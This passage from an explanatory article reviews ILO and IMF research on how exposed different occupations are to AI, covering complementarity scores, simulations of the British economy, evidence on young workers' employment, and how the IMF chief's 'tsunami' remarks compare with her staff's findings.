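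Other professionals score much lower. The ILO gives lawyers a mean score of 0.36 and classes them as "minimal exposure". It classes judges as "not exposed", although they rank sixth on the AIOE index. The ILO's scores describe AI at the start of 2025, so the mean of 0.53 for software developers probably understates what AI can do in their jobs now that it can complete long programming tasks.

Another ILO paper, *Disruption without Dividend* (2026), again found that developing economies are less exposed to automation than rich ones but have similar potential for augmentation, though workers without good digital access may not get the benefits.

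### Call-centre jobs

Call-centre staff are among the most exposed workers in the ILO's ranking. In the 2025 scores, staff who answer customers' questions by phone average 0.58, and those who sell by phone average 0.61, enough for the top exposure level. The work is important to some developing economies. Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond note that India and the Philippines dominate the industry, and that Philippine call centres employed half a million people in 2016, 53% of them women.

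Both countries could lose some of this work to AI. But Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond also think the countries' strength in outsourcing, digital infrastructure and skilled workers could help them build new industries.

New industries may not help the people who lose the old jobs, and losing a job to automation can be costly even in a rich country. The ILO researchers cite a study of Dutch workers between 2010 and 2016, in which those who lost their jobs to automation missed out on wages worth 9% of a year's pay over the next five years. Benefits replaced only part of the lost wages. Workers in countries with weaker unemployment insurance and less help in finding work would have less to fall back on.

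## The IMF note: 40% of jobs exposed, and how many of them at risk

The ILO's researchers used the spread of a job's task scores to judge whether AI would replace the worker or help. In the IMF staff note of January 2024, Cazzaniga and colleagues looked instead at the setting of the work, including how much harm a mistake could do and how much of the job is done face to face. They concluded that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies were highly exposed to AI, and that it might harm workers in about half of those jobs.

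### Judges, clerks and telemarketers

Cazzaniga and colleagues scored each occupation for exposure and complementarity. The exposure score comes from the AIOE index and measures how closely AI applications match the abilities a job needs. The complementarity score measures how far the job's circumstances shield the worker from replacement. Carlo Pizzinelli, who co-wrote the note, developed the complementarity index with other economists in 2023.

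The complementarity index uses O*NET data on six features of a job, which Cazzaniga and colleagues list in their slides as communication, responsibility, physical conditions, criticality, routine and skills. A job scores higher if, for example, the worker speaks in public, is responsible for other people's health, makes decisions where errors would be serious, or needs long training.

Judges are highly exposed because AI has become good at analysing text. But the economists thought society was unlikely to let unsupervised AI make rulings, so they expected AI to make judges more productive. Clerical workers are also very exposed and have less of this protection. Telemarketers are the economists' prime example of high exposure and low complementarity. Complementarity hardly matters for dishwashers, because AI can do so little of their job.

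The economists can also combine the two scores into one:

$$\text{C-AIOE}=\text{AIOE}\times\left[1-(\theta-\theta_{\min})\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the occupation's complementarity and $\theta_{\min}$ is the lowest complementarity of any occupation. Suppose a judge and a clerk both have an exposure of 0.8, and $\theta_{\min}$ is 0.4. If $\theta$ is 0.8 for the judge and 0.5 for the clerk, the judge's adjusted exposure is 0.48 and the clerk's is 0.72. In the real data, clerical jobs have the highest adjusted exposure of any broad group, which agrees with the ILO's finding. The adjustment greatly lowers the scores of managers and professionals.

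For their headline figures, Cazzaniga and colleagues kept the scores separate and sorted employment into groups:

| Share of employment | High exposure, high complementarity | High exposure, low complementarity | All highly exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27% | 33% | 60% |
| Emerging markets | 16% | 24% | 40% |
| Low-income countries | 8% | 18% | 26% |

The mix of jobs explains most of the differences between countries. Almost 70% of British workers are in highly exposed occupations, which include most professional, managerial and clerical jobs. In India, where most people work in crafts, farming or low-skilled jobs, the share is 26%. Poorer countries have a smaller share of exposed jobs, but more of those jobs are vulnerable because they have low complementarity with AI (about 69% in low-income countries, compared with 55% in advanced economies).

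### The cut-offs behind the percentages

In the note, an occupation has "high" exposure if it ranks above the median, so half of all occupations qualify by definition. The 40% is the share of the world's workers in those occupations. Cazzaniga and colleagues acknowledge that both of their measures are relative. The figure is therefore better for comparing countries, such as Britain and India, than for judging how much of the world's work AI can do.

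Some jobs are also close to the cut-off for high exposure. The economists name surgeons among the highly exposed workers whom AI is likely to help, but surgeons rank near the middle of the AIOE index. A slightly stricter cut-off would probably put them in the low-exposure group with dishwashers.

The economists used a stricter threshold for exposure in their model of how AI could change incomes. There, a job counts as exposed only if its AIOE score is in the top 30%, weighted by hours worked. They chose this threshold to make AI comparable with earlier episodes of automation. It seems to imply that about 30% of British working hours are exposed, less than half the share of British jobs exposed under the headline measure.

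The note also splits high from low complementarity at the median, which makes it less surprising that about half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies count as at risk. With a cut-off at the 70th percentile, the same scores would have put many more jobs in that group.

Complementarity also depends on what people will let AI do unsupervised, which Pizzinelli and colleagues judged case by case. Cazzaniga and colleagues expect this to change as AI makes fewer errors, and to differ between countries. For example, patients may welcome consulting an AI where trained doctors are scarce. But if people everywhere became more willing to trust AI, the split between high and low complementarity might not change, because it is made at the median and so depends only on how occupations compare with one another.

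The economists acknowledge in a footnote that higher productivity could reduce demand for some workers even in high-complementarity jobs. They also warn that people without AI skills could lose out in jobs where AI helps others.

### Women, graduates and high earners

In most of the six countries that Cazzaniga and colleagues studied in detail, women are more likely than men to have highly exposed jobs. These jobs are split about equally between high and low complementarity, so the economists conclude that women face both greater risks and greater opportunities. India is an exception, probably because so many women there work in farming.

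Exposure also rises with education, mostly because graduates hold more of the jobs with high complementarity. The pattern for income is similar. Jobs that AI is likely to help are concentrated among high earners. Vulnerable jobs are spread fairly evenly across income levels, whereas earlier automation mainly threatened middle earners.

Workers who lose an exposed job may not be able to move to a better-protected one. Using surveys from Britain and Brazil, the economists found that more than a third of graduates who left jobs with low complementarity moved to jobs with high complementarity. People without degrees were less likely to make that move. Older workers were less likely than younger ones to find a new job within a year of becoming unemployed.

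### Three simulations of the British economy

Cazzaniga and colleagues built a model of the British economy to estimate AI's effect on incomes, and ran three scenarios. In all of them, AI reaches its maximum potential use and 5.5 percentage points of national income shift from labour to the owners of capital, as happened in Britain between 1980 and 2014.

If AI only slightly raises the demand for jobs with high complementarity, output grows by almost 10%. High earners lose some pay because their work is more exposed, which narrows pay inequality. But their investments bring in more, so their total income still rises and wealth inequality widens.

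If AI strongly raises the demand for those jobs, output grows by about the same amount, but the gains are distributed very differently. Low earners' total income falls by 2%, while the highest earners' rises by almost 8%.

In the most optimistic scenario, AI also makes workers more productive. Output rises by 16%, and everyone gains, from 2% for low earners to almost 14% for high earners. Without the productivity boost, low earners would be worse off. The economists set the boost at close to 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, which matches Goldman Sachs's main estimate, and they cite the bank's discussion of the evidence.

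None of the scenarios includes an estimate of how many people would lose their jobs. In the model, people supply the same amount of work whatever the wage, so displacement appears as lower pay instead of unemployment. The fall in labour's share of income is also an assumption, based on the effects of computers and industrial robots. If AI took over more work than they did, people who live mainly on their wages could lose more.

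### Are clerical jobs stepping stones?

Graduates in Britain and Brazil often start in jobs with low complementarity and move to jobs with high complementarity in their twenties and thirties. Cazzaniga and colleagues worried that if clerical and similar jobs are stepping stones, losing them would make it harder for graduates to start a career. But they thought AI might also help young people gain experience faster. In one study of customer support, an AI assistant raised the productivity of inexperienced workers most.

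The best-known test comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who analysed payroll records covering millions of American workers. They found a 13% relative decline in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations after the release of ChatGPT, according to *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, a later IMF staff note (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Employment of more experienced people in the same occupations held steady or grew. The decline affected young people in customer service, so a tool that helps beginners do better work doesn't necessarily make employers hire more of them. It also affected young software developers, which suggests that the problem extends well beyond clerical work.

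In an August 2026 update, the researchers found that employment of young workers in exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in less exposed jobs. The fall was greater in jobs that rely on codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach. Experienced workers did better in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice. This fits the idea that AI competes most directly with what new graduates have to offer.

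The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which published the update, calls the patterns descriptive and says other forces could explain part of the gap. According to Politis' *AI Is Hitting Young Workers Hardest, Stanford Study Finds*, the gaps shrink once the researchers account for differences in education, and some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used.

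Studies of the whole labour market find much smaller effects. The Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, found little sign of widespread disruption when it looked at the government's household survey, though employment had declined somewhat among workers aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed jobs. Research summarised in the San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* also linked exposure to falling employment only among the young, and found at most a slight effect on overall unemployment. Young people's employment fell mainly because fewer people were moving straight into work from outside the labour force, and layoffs played little part.

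These results are compatible with the payroll study, since workers in their early twenties are a small part of the workforce. The San Francisco finding is also what we would expect if young people were missing out on entry-level jobs. The worry about losing these jobs as stepping stones depends on whether young people later reach senior jobs by another route, and it is too early to know whether they will.

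By contrast, Jaumotte and colleagues cite a study in France in which firms that adopted AI were more likely to expand hiring across different types of workers. They caution that such a study can miss job losses at competitors that lose customers to those firms.

### From the staff note to the "tsunami"

Cazzaniga and colleagues assumed that industries would stay the same size and that the tasks in each job would not change, so they considered their results more relevant to the short and medium term. They did not estimate how quickly firms would adopt AI or what adoption would cost them, and they compared the uncertainty about AI with the uncertainty about electricity when it was new. The note also includes the usual disclaimer that its views are not necessarily those of the IMF.

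The IMF's blog post *AI Will Transform the Global Economy. Let's Make Sure It Benefits Humanity* (2024), in which managing director Kristalina Georgieva presented the research, already used firmer wording. According to the line introducing the post, AI "will affect almost 40 percent of jobs around the world". In the body of the post, Georgieva kept closer to the staff's findings, writing that about half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies might benefit, that the other half might see lower wages and less hiring, and that some jobs could disappear "in the most extreme cases".

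Four months later, at an event in Zurich, Georgieva compared AI's arrival in the labour market to a tsunami. *AI will hit the labor market like a ‘tsunami,’ IMF chief warns* (Confino, 2024) described the January report as her work, although IMF staff wrote it and she wrote only the blog post.

She repeated the comparison at Davos in January 2026. According to the broadcaster Arise, she expected AI to affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies "over the next years", with each job "either enhanced or eliminated or transformed". The staff's ranking had no dates, but she turned it into a forecast. In the same remarks, though, she said total employment seemed to be rising slightly, because people whose jobs AI had improved were earning more and spending it in places such as restaurants.

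By the IMF's annual meetings in Bangkok in October 2026, the fund's chief was calling AI a "slow-moving tsunami" (The Irish Times, *‘A slow-moving tsunami’*, 2026). *IMF chief warns AI’s ‘slow-moving tsunami’ is coming* (Fore, 2026) quotes her there urging people to "burst the myth that AI is shrinking demand for people". She thought that for now AI was shifting demand rather than reducing it, though this might change. Her main concern was that young people who would normally start in routine jobs might end up working in coffee shops.

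Later that week Georgieva went further, saying that repetitive work "will be gone" but that the net effect on jobs was positive (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*). The IMF's staff have not predicted that all such work will disappear. Georgieva (2026) was much more cautious in a blog post published the day before, *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, where she described 40% of jobs as "exposed" and saw "no apparent impact on the job market" so far. Her written summaries are generally a better guide to the IMF's research than her speeches.

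### The IMF's newer research

Since the 2024 note, IMF economists have shifted from estimating AI's possible effects to studying what employers and workers are doing. In their January 2026 note, Jaumotte and colleagues used online job advertisements to study demand for skills that were rare or unknown a decade earlier. In advanced economies, about one advertisement in ten asks for at least one of these new skills, and more than half of the skills involve information technology.

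New skills in general seem to be good for employment. In local US labour markets, each one-percentage-point rise in the share of job advertisements listing new skills raised average wages by 2.3% and employment by 1.3%. High-skilled workers gained most. Low-skilled workers also gained, probably because better-paid people bought more services. Middle-skilled office workers saw no clear benefit.

Demand for AI skills, by contrast, did not raise overall employment, and it was associated with lower employment in jobs with high exposure and low complementarity. Five years after the skills appeared, regions with one percentage point more demand for them than others had 6.3% lower employment in those jobs. Demand had risen by 0.57 points, and multiplying the two figures gives the note's headline estimate of 3.6%. The researchers found no significant effect in jobs with high exposure and high complementarity.

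This is some of the best evidence for the complementarity index, because the two groups of exposed jobs fared differently, as Cazzaniga and colleagues had expected. But employment in jobs with low exposure was also 4% to 5% lower one and three years after the AI skills arrived. Jaumotte and colleagues suggest that losses elsewhere in the local economy may have spread to these jobs. Or the regions may have differed in ways unrelated to AI. The five-year figure must also reflect skills that employers began asking for before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about the effects of the much more capable systems of 2026.

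In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an IMF working paper published in July, Fan and Nguyen (2026) measured how people actually use AI. They valued the time it currently saves at $2.7 trillion, or 3.4% of GDP. In developing economies, they found little use outside a small group of professionals, and language was a barrier in countries where English is not an official language. High exposure there may therefore have little effect until more people can use AI.

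The IMF's largest recent study of hiring appeared in October. According to a Korean account of the research, *IMF 아시아 AI 일자리 보고서* (Lee, 2026), IMF economists examined about 40 million online job advertisements from 19 Asian economies, up to April 2026. They compared occupations within the same country, industry and month, and allowed for how easily people could do each job from home. Advertisements for jobs highly exposed to AI fell by almost 10% relative to those for less exposed jobs.

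Georgieva's October blog post leaves out the comparison and describes this as a 10% decline in employers' demand. But exposed jobs can fall behind less exposed ones without employers advertising fewer of them. If advertisements for exposed jobs stayed level while those for less exposed jobs rose by 10%, the exposed jobs would fall about 9% behind.

The gap opened at about the time AI became able to complete tasks that take a person an hour, but it did not widen when AI progressed to tasks that take a day. The IMF concluded that AI was changing work more than eliminating it. Slow adoption could also explain why the gap stopped growing, since only about 6% of firms were asking for AI skills, and hiring at those firms was growing faster than at others. Workers had barely begun to adjust. About 5% changed occupation each year, and the economists saw no movement towards less exposed jobs.
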